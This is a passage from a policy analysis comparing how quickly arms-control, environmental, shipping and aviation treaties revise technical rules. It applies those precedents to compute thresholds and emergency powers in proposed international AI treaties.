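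The printed list took much longer to fix. On March 10, 2020, the government announced a bill to delete the list (Global Affairs Canada, *Government of Canada amends Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act*, 2020). That bill died when the government ended the parliamentary session in August, and a second died when the 2021 election was called. The third, *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (Parliament of Canada), was introduced in June 2022 and became law on June 20, 2024. Both the governing Liberals and the opposition Conservatives supported it in debate (openparliament.ca).

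So a short bill that both main parties wanted took more than four years and three attempts to pass. The delay caused Canada no trouble because of the clause that gave the convention priority. Daley's agreement would also rely on national law. If that law had its own copy of the compute threshold and no such clause, companies could keep following the old figure for years after the two governments agreed on a new one.

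### How much of the delay was politics?

The table below shows how the two revisions fit the five stages of revision time. Environmental sampling has its own column because the IAEA could introduce it without new legal authority.

| Stage | IAEA: environmental sampling | IAEA: Additional Protocol | OPCW: Novichok listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Mid-1991 | Mid-1991 | March 2018 |
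| Devise a fix | 1993–1995 | 1993–1996 | By October 2018 |
| Decide | June 1995 | May 1997 | November 2019 |
| Bring it into force | No further step | From December 1997, one state at a time | June 2020, for all states |
| Put it into use | From 1996 | As each state's protocol took effect | Declarations from October 2020, first reference data in March 2021 |
| Total | About 5 years | 6.5 years (Australia) to 21 years (Iraq) | About 3 years |

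The 826 days between the Novichok poisoning and entry into force can be roughly divided between procedure and politics. Article XV's timetable takes 360 days when nobody objects, and the objections added 240. The other 226 days passed before there was a proposal, while laboratories and advisers did their work, governments misunderstood the procedure, and the three sponsors drafted their text.

The 240 days were partly due to the Conference's calendar. It normally meets once a year, so an objection made in April had to wait until November. States can call a special session, as they did in June 2018 over the naming of users of chemical weapons, but they did not call one for the schedules. The 360 days could also have been reduced, because the council could have acted before its deadline and the Conference could have shortened the final 180 days. If governments had regarded the matter as an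 emergency, they could have finished several months sooner under the same rules.

Western governments had little reason to push for adding Novichoks to the list of controlled chemicals, because poisoning people with them was already illegal. Counted from when those governments knew that the list was incomplete, the revision took more than 25 years instead of two or three. Almost all of that delay was deliberate, because they thought the risk of publicizing the agents outweighed the benefit of listing them. A state that discovers a way around an AI inspection method may face the same choice, since reporting it would reveal both what its intelligence services know and how others could cheat.

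The IAEA's longest delays came from waiting for governments to consent. The secretariat and the Board took six years to discover the extent of the problem, test remedies and agree on the protocol. Governments then took up to 15 more years to accept it, or never did. Some objected to the inspections themselves, while others, like the United States, supported the protocol but were in no hurry. Quicker procedures would help with the governments that were in no hurry but would do little about those that objected. The OPCW's rule that a change binds all members after 180 days removed this stage almost entirely, and it is the main reason the chemical revision was so much faster.

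But the OPCW also had an easier job, because the Novichok case added a few chemicals to a list and inspectors went on doing the same kind of work. Costello told the Canadian senators that the chemicals had no industrial use, so the effect on ordinary Canadians was practically nil. The nearest equivalent in an AI agreement would be a new compute threshold or a new definition of a covered chip cluster, but either might cost companies a great deal of money. If inspectors needed new equipment or access to new places, as they did after Iraq, the IAEA's five years and more would be a better guide to how long the change would take.

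A compute threshold with a tenfold margin might last about two years. Article XV's 360-day process could be completed in that time if somebody made a proposal in the first year, but the Novichok listing took 826 days, which would be too long.

The IAEA and the OPCW were both revising their methods to deal with old technology. Iraq's calutrons were a 1940s design, and Soviet chemists had begun work on Novichoks in the 1970s. The record therefore shows how long revisions took when a shock had exposed an old gap and the technology was changing relatively little. If their methods went out of date every two years, the inspectorates might move faster, since their staff would get more practice and governments would expect the changes. They might also do worse, because reluctant governments would have more chances to object and the inspectorates would lose the years they have had to recover between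 disputes.

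## Are the fastest treaty procedures fast enough for AI?

The IAEA and the OPCW each took years to revise their methods, but a single quick enough precedent would refute the claim that AI verification needs faster revision than arms control has ever managed. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that ran from 2011 to 2026, may be one, because officials could change some of its rules with immediate effect. Treaties on the ozone layer, shipping and aviation also have quick procedures, though their members aren't inspecting each other's strategic technology.

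### Changes that took effect on signature

New START capped long-range nuclear weapons and set out in detail how inspectors would count them. It also created the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), in which American and Russian officials were to meet in Geneva at least twice a year. According to the US fact sheet *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010), the two sides could use the commission to change the treaty's protocol and annexes, as long as the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". A change that did affect them was an amendment and needed US Senate approval. Both sides had to agree to every change.

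The Bilateral Consultative Commission's first eight agreements, from *Agreement Number 1* (2012) to the eighth in October 2017, each took effect on the day the two commissioners signed it. Most were minor. One moved the date of an annual discussion, and another reset the reporting dates for 2018. The seventh, of April 11, 2017, revised the list of American radiation detectors and added rules for sealing their cases. It also required inspectors to remove any detector that proved able to measure radiation other than neutrons. Replacing one model of power meter with another would be a similar change for an AI inspectorate.

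The fourth agreement made some later revisions unnecessary by letting inspectors switch to a different make or model of tamper-detection equipment, as long as both countries could buy it commercially. The other side had 30 days to consent or to refuse and give its reasons.

The revised detector list entered into force immediately, but outsiders can't tell how long it took to negotiate because the commission's discussions were confidential. The fifth agreement, signed in February 2014, suggests that some changes were slow. It introduced a device for checking the position of a cover on Trident II missiles, and relied on a demonstration that the US Navy had hosted nine years earlier, under a previous treaty. The commission also needed both governments to attend. Russia called off a meeting due in November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later.

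The rule about substantive rights is a bigger limitation for AI. Replacing a power meter would probably qualify as a technical change, but lowering a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would not, because developers would have to declare, or give up, training runs they had been free to carry out. If negotiators copied New START, the secretariat's instruments could be changed in a day, but a change to the threshold would need Senate approval again, even though the threshold becomes outdated faster than most instruments.

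### Eight years to admit a digital camera

The Treaty on Open Skies let its members, eventually 34 of them, fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and take photographs. Cameras could resolve objects no smaller than 30 centimeters, enough to detect a tank but not its antenna. A commission of all the members could update the permitted types of sensor by consensus, without ratification, so replacing film with digital cameras was legally easy.

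According to Spitzer's *Cooperative transparency* (2019), the commercial shift to digital aerial cameras began in 2000, and intensive work on them under the treaty began in 2006. The treaty's working group on sensors had restarted in 2005 after more than seven years of inactivity. Its chairman described what followed in the OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010). In 2008 the group questioned seven camera manufacturers, and the United States arranged test flights over a target in Ohio. In 2009 the group practiced its procedures at a workshop in Vienna. By the time the commission adopted the main decisions in May and June 2010, Kodak had announced that it would discontinue two of the three films it made for the flights.

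No member had an approved digital camera yet. A dispute between Greece and Turkey over whether Cyprus could join then paralyzed the commission from January 2011 to July 2012. Russia presented the first digital system for certification in 2013, but the US government took eight months to sign the certificate because some of its agencies suspected that the camera could gather too much. According to Spitzer, the winning argument was that 30-centimeter resolution is equivalent whether the camera is digital or uses film. The system flew its first treaty mission in July 2014.

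That was eight years after the intensive work began and fourteen years after the technology reached the market, even though the change kept the same resolution limit. Writing the rules took about half of the eight years, and getting a camera certified and into the air took the rest.

The certificate didn't end the argument either. When Russia applied in 2016 to put digital sensors on another aircraft, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that the sensors would give Russia a significant advantage. Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* noted that American officials had been discussing digital sensors for a decade and that the United States was developing its own, and suggested that the real dispute was about the treaty's value. The War Zone's *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet* (2020) reported that the United States was still flying with film in April 2020. The United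 States left the treaty that November.

The switch to digital cameras under Open Skies probably took longer than an urgent change would. Film cameras still worked, so members could wait. Later adopters also had an easier time. Romania decided to pay for digital cameras in 2018 and had them installed by spring 2019, although they still needed certification. But the case shows that a light legal procedure does little to speed up a revision when rivals have to examine each other's equipment.

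### Adjusting the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can use a decision called an adjustment to tighten the limits or deadlines for chemicals that the protocol already controls, or to correct a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, the number that expresses its effect in a common unit. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which governments have to ratify.

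Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol*, the secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If members can't reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority. At first, that majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals the treaty controls. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced this condition with a requirement for a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other members. An adopted adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after the UN notifies them.

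Members adopted one set of adjustments on December 7, 1995, and most of them were due to take effect 242 days later, on August 5, 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). About 60 of those days passed before the UN sent the notice. Counting the six months' warning before the adoption, the process took at least 14 months.

AI negotiators could copy both kinds of adjustment. Assigning a number of H100-equivalents to a new chip is like assigning an ozone-depleting potential to a chemical, and lowering a compute threshold is like tightening the limit on a controlled chemical.

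### Silence as consent in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) began using tacit acceptance because its older procedure had stopped working. Changes to its 1960 safety convention needed formal acceptance by two-thirds of the members, so governments could block a change by failing to act. The IMO's *Conventions* explains that none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to enter into force.

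The *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), known as MARPOL, lets changes to its technical annexes take effect unless enough members object. After six months' notice, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a change. Members then have at least ten months to object. The change fails if a third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends, which is at least 16 months after adoption and 22 months after the proposal. A state can still exempt itself by declaring in time that it doesn't accept the change or that its express approval is necessary.

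After the tanker *Erika* spilled oil off France in December 1999, members agreed in April 2001 to retire single-hull tankers sooner, and the new schedule took effect in September 2003. The European Commission (2004) dates the adoption of a still tighter schedule to December 4, 2003, and its entry into force to April 5, 2005, almost exactly the 16-month minimum. The first revision took effect nearly four years after the spill, so even tacit acceptance allowed considerable delay before the vote.

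A much larger proposal, the Net-Zero Framework, has since been delayed. It would impose a fuel standard on ships and charge them for emissions above it. IMO members approved a draft in April 2025 and planned to adopt it that October, with tacit acceptance bringing it into force in late 2027. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, reports that many states instead supported explicit acceptance, which MARPOL also permits. That would have made the starting date uncertain and perhaps prevented the framework from ever taking effect. Before members could vote on the procedure, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting, and they postponed the whole matter for a year.

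They didn't adopt the framework in December 2026 either. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes a weaker outline that will now be the basis for negotiations. It would enter into force in 2029, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026). Yet the April 2025 session that approved the original draft also adopted changes to the technical code on nitrogen oxides by tacit acceptance, with the usual deadline for objections. States accept silence as consent for routine changes but fight over the procedure when a change would cost some of them a lot of money.

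### Opting out in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for aircraft, pilots and airports. Under its 1944 founding convention, its council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect after three months, or longer if the council chooses, unless a majority of all member states disapproves. A state that can't or won't follow the standard must notify ICAO of how its own rules differ, within 60 days of adoption if the council has changed an existing standard. This exempts only the state that gives notice.

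Preparing an ICAO standard takes up most of the time needed to introduce it. ICAO's *How long does it take for States to develop and agree* says that a standard usually takes about two years to go from first proposal to adoption. In March 2017, ICAO's council adopted a limit on carbon dioxide emissions from new aircraft. Payload Asia lists the limit as effective that July and applicable from January 1, 2018, but manufacturers of new designs did not have to meet it until 2020.

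ICAO can change the detailed instructions that accompany its standards more quickly. According to ICAO's *Information Related to Addendum No. 1*, a fire probably started by a portable battery caused an accident in January 2025, when cabin fires from lithium batteries were already increasing. ICAO's *New power bank restrictions will safeguard international aviation* (2026) announced a limit of two power banks per passenger and a ban on recharging them in flight. The council approved the rule on March 27, 2026, and it took effect the same day, about 14 months after the accident. The Novichok listing took almost twice as long to come into force after the Salisbury poisoning. But airlines can apply the battery rule without buying equipment or revealing secrets.

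### Would the United States and China accept such rules?

States accept these procedures partly because they want the same rules as everyone else. An airline needs foreign airports to admit its aircraft, and a shipowner doesn't want a different tanker design for every port. Governments can also act against those that stay outside the rules, such as by barring single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from their ports. Members of the Montreal Protocol base adjustments on regular scientific assessments, and a fund helps developing countries pay for the transition. None of these treaties requires a government to show a rival how its most valuable technology works.

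Some of this carries over to AI. Both sides of an agreement would want the same method for converting a new chip into H100-equivalents, since otherwise they would argue over every inventory. They might let a technical committee set the figure, much as countries let one set a chemical's ozone-depleting potential. They would have less reason to let a committee lower a compute threshold, which would hurt whichever country had more runs just below the old one. They would have the least reason to let it grant new access to a data center, because an inspector could learn things there that help the other side compete. Wasil and colleagues list intrusiveness and distrust between countries among the factors that would determine which inspections a state accepts.

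The ozone and shipping treaties are fast largely because a majority can overrule or ignore a few reluctant states. That would not work in a treaty between two countries, where a two-thirds majority means both of them and one objection is more than a third, so either country could block a change. Tacit acceptance would still help when a government had no objection but was slow to act, as the United States was in ratifying the Additional Protocol.

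ICAO's practice of letting members file differences would work even less well with two members. If China notified the secretariat that it would not allow a new monitoring device, the United States would be left with the old device or none. The warning would have some value in an agreement like Daley's, but the United States would probably refuse the device too.

A treaty between two rivals has an advantage, though, in getting strong inspections in the first place. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements on features such as how much access inspectors get and whether a state can refuse them. The highest-scoring treaties included START I, New START and the INF Treaty, all between Washington and Moscow, and the paper attributes this to the two sides having equal reason and ability to demand inspections of each other. The scores come from a two-day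 research event, depend on weights the team chose, and don't measure how fast states revised the agreements. But they suggest that adding members to outvote a reluctant state could mean settling for weaker inspections.

### How much a limit weakens while states wait

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a fixed compute threshold weakens by a factor of g^t over t years. The table compares this weakening with the treaty procedures. The first results column uses g = 3, and the others use the range of 16 to 27 from the newest estimate, Cotra's.

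| Waiting time | Procedure | g = 3 | g = 16 | g = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BCC agreement, from signature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 days | Consent to different tamper-detection equipment under New START; also how long an emergency change lasts in the MIRI draft without council approval | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 90 days | Shortest period for disapproving an ICAO standard | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 months | Change to an annex of the IAEA's Additional Protocol | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
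| 242 days | Montreal Protocol adjustments of 1995, from adoption | 2.1 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 16 months | MARPOL tanker rules of 2003, from adoption | 4.3 | 40 | 81 |
| 600 days | OPCW's Novichok listing, from proposal | 6 | 95 | 225 |
| 6 years | IAEA, from the discoveries in Iraq to the model Additional Protocol | 729 | 17 million | 390 million |

The shorter periods are more informative than the figures in the millions, which aren't forecasts because nobody expects such a pace to last six years. At the threefold rate, a threshold with a tenfold margin would hold through every procedure in the table except the last. At g = 16, which is a very uncertain rate, it would hold through the first five but not MARPOL's or the OPCW's. At Gundlach and colleagues' lower estimate of 2.1, a 600-day wait would weaken the threshold only 3.4-fold.

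These calculations understate the total delay, because most of the waiting times begin only after somebody has proposed or adopted a change. Suppose the secretariat takes six months to notice that a threshold is failing and work out a new one, and states then take four months to adopt it. If the new threshold requires a smaller cluster limit, they may also need the 120 days that the MIRI draft initially allows for finding and registering clusters. The total is about 14 months, during which the old threshold weakens 3.6-fold at g = 3 and 25-fold at g = 16. At the faster rate, a tenfold margin would run out even though the legal step took only four months.

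The speed of the legal procedure matters even less if the revision needs new hardware, which could take years to develop and install. The table also leaves out sudden failures, such as a broken signature scheme or a jump in efficiency.

Delay affects the new limit as well as the old one. If states propose a threshold that suits current algorithms and it takes effect 600 days later, it will already be six times too high at g = 3. To avoid this, they would have to propose a threshold six times lower than they currently need and persuade companies to accept it based on a forecast.

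### Does "any" hold?

AI verification would need to make substantive changes to its methods faster than arms control bodies have. The OPCW took about three years to make such a change, the IAEA at least five and the Open Skies members eight. A compute threshold with a tenfold margin would last about two years, even if algorithmic progress were threefold a year. States would have as long as the OPCW took only if the lowest estimates of algorithmic progress were right.

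The claim is wrong about the quickest legal procedures. Changes to the Additional Protocol's annexes can take effect in four months. Even at g = 27, a threshold would lose less than a third of a tenfold margin in that time, measured by the factor in the table. The BCC's changes took effect immediately. Negotiators who wanted a fast procedure for AI could therefore find one in arms control without turning to shipping or aviation.

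Neither form of the claim holds for small equipment changes. New START's inspectors had a 30-day procedure for replacing one tamper detector with another, and the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) revised the list of radiation detectors without an amendment. But arms control has no example of rivals using a fast procedure to tighten a limit that one of them wanted to leave unchanged. The BCC had no power to do that, and the IAEA's Board has never used its four-month procedure.

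## How much should a secretariat be able to change without states' consent?

Two draft AI treaties would let the director-general change the most important limits immediately, without asking any government first. The drafts differ over which states must approve the change afterwards. The EU already has a different process for revising its compute threshold. That process is slower, but harder for a single government to block.

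### Three ways to divide the power

In the MIRI draft of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, the director-general can change compute thresholds, cluster sizes and the boundaries of restricted research in an emergency. The only condition is that inaction would pose a security risk, and the director-general decides whether it would. The executive council has two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so either can end an emergency change after 30 days by withholding its approval. The secretariat proposes less urgent changes to definitions and inspection methods, and either government can veto those too.

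Amendments to the main text also need only the council's consensus. Other members may suggest amendments, but the council can ignore their suggestions, and whatever it adopts binds everyone. Two governments could therefore rewrite every other member's obligations. A state that objected could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over its covered chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

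The other draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The treaty's 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. The director-general has the same 30-day emergency power, but the council has at most 24 hours to seek consensus on keeping a change before it decides by majority. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attended, six votes could keep a new threshold in force over the objections of both the United States and China. Ordinary changes to definitions and inspection methods also need a council majority. The drafters say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, so the text is best read as a sketch.

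The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for its developer. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend that figure when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it outdated. The Commission does this by delegated act, a type of rule that EU legislators can authorize it to make on non-essential points. It adopts the change after consulting experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.

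An objection in the Council needs a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single country, however large, can stop a change. The Commission's authority lasts five years at a time, and the Parliament or the Council can revoke it sooner. But EU members had accepted majority voting and a common court long before anyone proposed a compute threshold, and crossing the EU's threshold doesn't bring a rival state's inspectors into a data center.

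### Ninety days of silence

Amending the main text of the book's treaty is much harder than changing a definition. Under *Article XIV*, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and every party must then accept it. Under the same article, a proposal that the council recommends to all the parties counts as approved if none of them rejects it within 90 days. The two rules are consistent if a party's silence during those 90 days counts as acceptance. A government would then be unable to block an amendment simply by not replying.

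Under the clause, one rejection is still enough to defeat the amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives states 90 days to object to technical changes, but a conference can overrule an objection. The book's treaty has no such second stage. If it had 190 parties, and each independently had a 1% chance of rejecting a proposal, the chance that none would reject it would be 0.99^190, or about 15%.

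The clause might even produce more rejections. Many governments need their legislature's approval before they accept a new treaty obligation, and 90 days may be too short to get it. A careful government would reject the proposal to avoid being bound by its silence. MARPOL, the shipping pollution treaty, avoids this problem by letting a state exempt itself without blocking the change for others.

### The memory amendment as a test

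In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit to its definition of a covered chip cluster. The change is a useful test of the procedures because it is hard to classify. An inspector might call it an adjusted limit, but some owners would call it a new obligation. MIRI points out that the change prohibited nothing new, and it didn't alter the duties of registered owners. But some owners who previously had no duties would have to move their chips to a declared facility, accept continuous monitoring and give notice before moving them again.

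The emergency power in the MIRI draft covers the "size" of a cluster, and memory is arguably another measure of size. Scher and colleagues also expect the secretariat to revise the definition as needed. But their example, lowering the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, changes only the number, while a memory limit would change what inspectors count. An unwilling government could object on that basis. It could also deny that there was an emergency, since the training method behind the amendment had been public since 2023. The director-general could reply with MIRI's estimate that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret training network and forces its operators to use five times as many sites.

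Between the United States and China, classifying a change as a technical adjustment or a full amendment would matter only for the first 30 days, because after that both governments have to agree to either one. In the book's treaty, the classification would decide the outcome, because an adjustment needs a council majority and an amendment needs every party. The draft names nobody to classify changes, so a dispute would go to the executive council, which would be ruling on the extent of its own power. The EU handles this better, because its Court of Justice can annul a delegated act that exceeds the Commission's authority.

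The AI Act has no registration limit for chip clusters, so the EU row in the table below assumes one that the Commission could revise under the same terms as the Act's compute threshold. The Commission could probably add a memory limit, because Article 51 lets it supplement the benchmarks and indicators as well as amend the figures.

| Route for the memory amendment | Earliest legal effect | Who can stop it |
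|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, emergency change | Same day, for 30 days | The United States or China, by withholding approval |
| MIRI draft, ordinary change or amendment | As soon as both governments agree | The United States or China |
| Book's treaty, change of definition | Same day in an emergency, otherwise after a council vote | A majority of the council members voting |
| Book's treaty, amendment | 90 days after the council recommends it | Any party |
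| EU-style delegated act | Three to six months after adoption | The European Parliament or a qualified majority of governments |

Making this amendment legally binding on the first day would achieve very little. The MIRI draft sets no period for registering clusters added by a later change. If states took the 120 days they have at the outset, an emergency change would lapse after 30 days, well before they finished. An owner who expected Washington or Beijing to withhold approval would have good reason to do nothing for that month. A lower compute threshold for training is different, because a developer can stop a training run the same day. The emergency power is therefore much more useful for limits on training than for limits on owning chips.

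### Inspections expose secrets

Governments have good reasons to want a vote on each revision. The most important is that inspectors can learn things that would help in a war, such as where a base is vulnerable. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses this problem to explain why states keep paying for arms races when an agreement could leave both sides better off. A state could ease fears of cheating by letting inspectors go everywhere, but that access would also expose its military weaknesses.

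Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. In simplified notation, the first state will keep to the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects one that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the deal's total benefit, G is what the cheater gains from success compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The factor δ, a little below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

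An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive the required detection rate is to a secret program's chance of success. Let S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.2, and treat δ as 1. If a secret program has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring must detect at least 33% of unfinished programs. If that chance doubles to 20%, monitoring must detect about 88%.

The deal must also limit openness for security reasons. If the monitoring state learns too much, it would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the agreement. If that limit corresponds to 60% detection, only the first of the two deals is possible, no matter how well anyone designs the inspections.

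Coe and Vaynman don't discuss AI, but their model applies to a secretariat's power to revise its methods. Better algorithms would raise the model's λ by letting a small hidden cluster succeed sooner. A competent secretariat would respond with closer monitoring, because its job is to detect violations. The state knows what else there is to find in its data centers and the secretariat doesn't, so the secretariat could easily push monitoring past the level the state can safely allow. That is a reason to give the state the decision.

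Coe and Vaynman's historical cases suggest that the problem is common. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of the 1990s because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but its obstruction left other governments unconvinced. Between the world wars, the great powers had the most success with limits on large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements similarly covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

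In the model, the trade-off is most severe when the restricted technology resembles civilian technology and when other secrets are kept in the same place. AI data centers have both problems. The same chips can be used to train a prohibited AI model, answer customers' questions or analyze intelligence, and the evidence that a training run was legal may be stored with the developer's training methods and the finished model.

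Daley applies this argument to AI and adds that the trade-off can get worse over time. Each additional check may reveal something valuable, but restricting the check leaves doubt about compliance. Better AI tools for analyzing inspection data help inspectors detect more violations, but also let a rival infer more about everything else. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then point to the remaining doubt and demand more intrusive checks. Daley calls these problems recursive, meaning that an improvement in one can make another worse.

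An inspection method can become more intrusive without being revised. A state might agree to hand over power readings in 2027 because they show only how hard its chips are working, then find in 2029 that new software can reconstruct details of its training methods from the same readings. That state would want the secretariat to stop collecting the data immediately, without waiting for its rival's consent, which weakens the case for making every revision slow.

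### Who gains from a revision, and what counts as a violation?

A rival could also use revisions to gain an advantage, and even a well-meant revision can have unequal effects. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has about 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed but more memory, at 96 gigabytes compared with 80. MIRI's original definition let an owner keep about 107 H20s at one site without registering them. The revised definition lowers that limit to 13 but keeps the H100 limit at 16. MIRI had a sound technical reason for the change, but a Chinese negotiator would notice at once that it sharply cut the allowance for China's chip but not for the standard American one.

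Consent matters even more because crossing a limit can justify the use of force. Under the MIRI draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they intended. Other states may then take "protective actions", which can include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. By lowering a threshold, the director-general could therefore widen the grounds for using force before any government had agreed to the change.

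Frequent changes would also make violations harder to judge. Suppose a developer begins a 100-day run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is legal under the 10^24 limit, and on day 60 the director-general lowers the limit to 5 × 10^23. By then the run has used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and it will cross the new limit within three days. The draft requires a state to halt any run it discovers above the limit, and the run can resume only with the secretariat's approval. It has no special rule for runs that were legal when they started. If the change lapsed on day 90, the run would have been legal, then illegal, then legal again. Iran and the IAEA argued for years over which of two versions of a reporting rule applied, and an AI agreement with monthly changes could lead to many such arguments.

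### What did the legislature agree to?

When a legislature approves a treaty, it approves a particular text. An American case about a pesticide shows what can happen when an international body fills in the details later.

In 1997 the members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, agreed that by 2005 developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a gas that farmers injected into soil to kill pests. The only exceptions would be uses that the members later agreed were critical. In March 2004 the members allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for critical uses, including up to 7,659 tons of new production. They also told governments to take existing stocks into account. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorized all 7,659 tons without subtracting those stocks, although they appeared to be at least as large as the whole US allowance. The Natural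 Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA.

The group lost in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the members' later decisions were "not 'law'" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts couldn't enforce them. If the decisions were law, the court reasoned, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed a treaty to be amended without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The court imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, and said that if officials from the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think they had changed American law. It treated the ozone decisions as political commitments for governments to enforce through negotiation.

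The ruling is narrower than it may sound. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, describes the attention commentators paid to the court's constitutional remarks. But a journal's case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), classes those remarks as dicta, meaning they don't bind later courts. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the decisions did not interpret an ambiguous treaty term. He also wrote that the court had left open whether the United States must follow the rulings of an international tribunal whose authority it has accepted.

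The case also didn't concern adjustment, the protocol's quick procedure for tightening limits, since both sides agreed that the 2004 decision was not an adjustment. The Clean Air Act defines the protocol to include adjustments that its members adopt, so Congress had accepted those in advance. But for methyl bromide, Congress later ordered the EPA to follow the protocol's schedule as it stood on October 21, 1998, and to be no stricter. Congress has therefore tied American law both to the protocol as it changes and to the protocol as it stood on a particular day.

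If the United States joined an AI agreement, a new compute threshold might bind the government internationally while leaving American companies free to follow the old one. Congress could prevent this by authorizing an agency to issue matching rules whenever the secretariat changed a limit. The agency would have to move faster than the Commerce Department did on its H200 export rule, which took 38 days, longer than an emergency change in the MIRI draft would last.

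### What would each safeguard cost?

Each of these objections has a partial answer, though most of the answers add some delay. Mistakes about access are harder to undo than mistakes about limits, because a state can't make foreign inspectors forget training code it has shown them. A developer who stops a training run for a month because of a mistaken limit loses money but can start again.

**Expiry dates** work well for limits but badly for access. They don't delay a change, and a government that dislikes a new threshold knows it will end. But once a state has registered its newly covered clusters, its rival knows where they are, even after the change lapses. States could reduce this problem by submitting the new registrations sealed, for the secretariat to open only after the council approves the change. This would delay inspectors by up to 30 days, which matters little when registration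 takes months anyway. A longer expiry period, perhaps 180 days, would give owners more reason to comply, but a mistaken change would also stay in force longer.

**Objection periods** protect consent more directly, because no change takes effect until governments have had a chance to refuse it, but they delay each change by the full length of the period. Over the EU's maximum of six months, a threshold weakens by a factor of 1.7 if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and by a factor of 4 at the much less certain sixteenfold rate. States could avoid the delay by applying the change provisionally during the objection period, but a successful objection would then reverse a rule that companies had already begun to follow.

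**Limits on what may change** best address the legislatures' concerns, since a parliament can ratify a range instead of a single number. Suppose states approve a threshold of 10^24 FLOP and let the secretariat lower it as far as 10^23. If the dangerous ability takes 10^25 FLOP today and efficiency triples each year, states wouldn't need to approve a lower figure for about 4.2 years, compared with 2.1 years under a fixed threshold. If efficiency grows sixteenfold each year, they would need to approve one after about 1.7 years, even with the range.

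This safeguard adds no delay to changes within the range, but changes outside it face the full delay, and a large enough jump in efficiency could exhaust the range in one step. For inspection methods, the equivalent would be a closed list of what inspectors may measure. The secretariat could replace one power meter with another but couldn't start copying memory. A cluster limit would also need a cap on the number of new sites that a change could bring in, because lowering the limit opens more sites to inspection.

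Compensation can make added intrusion easier to accept. Governments could pay owners for moving their chips, and the MIRI draft would let owners of small clusters keep using them remotely after the move. States could also trade one form of intrusion for another. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and only the council can change that number. To use a more revealing sensor, the secretariat might have to give up several of those inspections. Agreeing on the terms of such trades in advance would avoid delay later, whereas bargaining over each revision could take as long as asking for consent. Payment also won't help much when the intrusion puts at risk a military secret or a lead in AI that a government thinks is decisive.

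**Review after the fact** doesn't slow changes down, but it comes too late to protect secrets. The MIRI draft has a review conference every three years, and Scher and colleagues concede that the interval may have to be shorter. Thresholds may last only two years, so the conference would often be discussing limits that had already failed. A small panel of technical experts could examine each emergency change within weeks and publish its reasons, which would discourage a director-general from calling every loophole an emergency.

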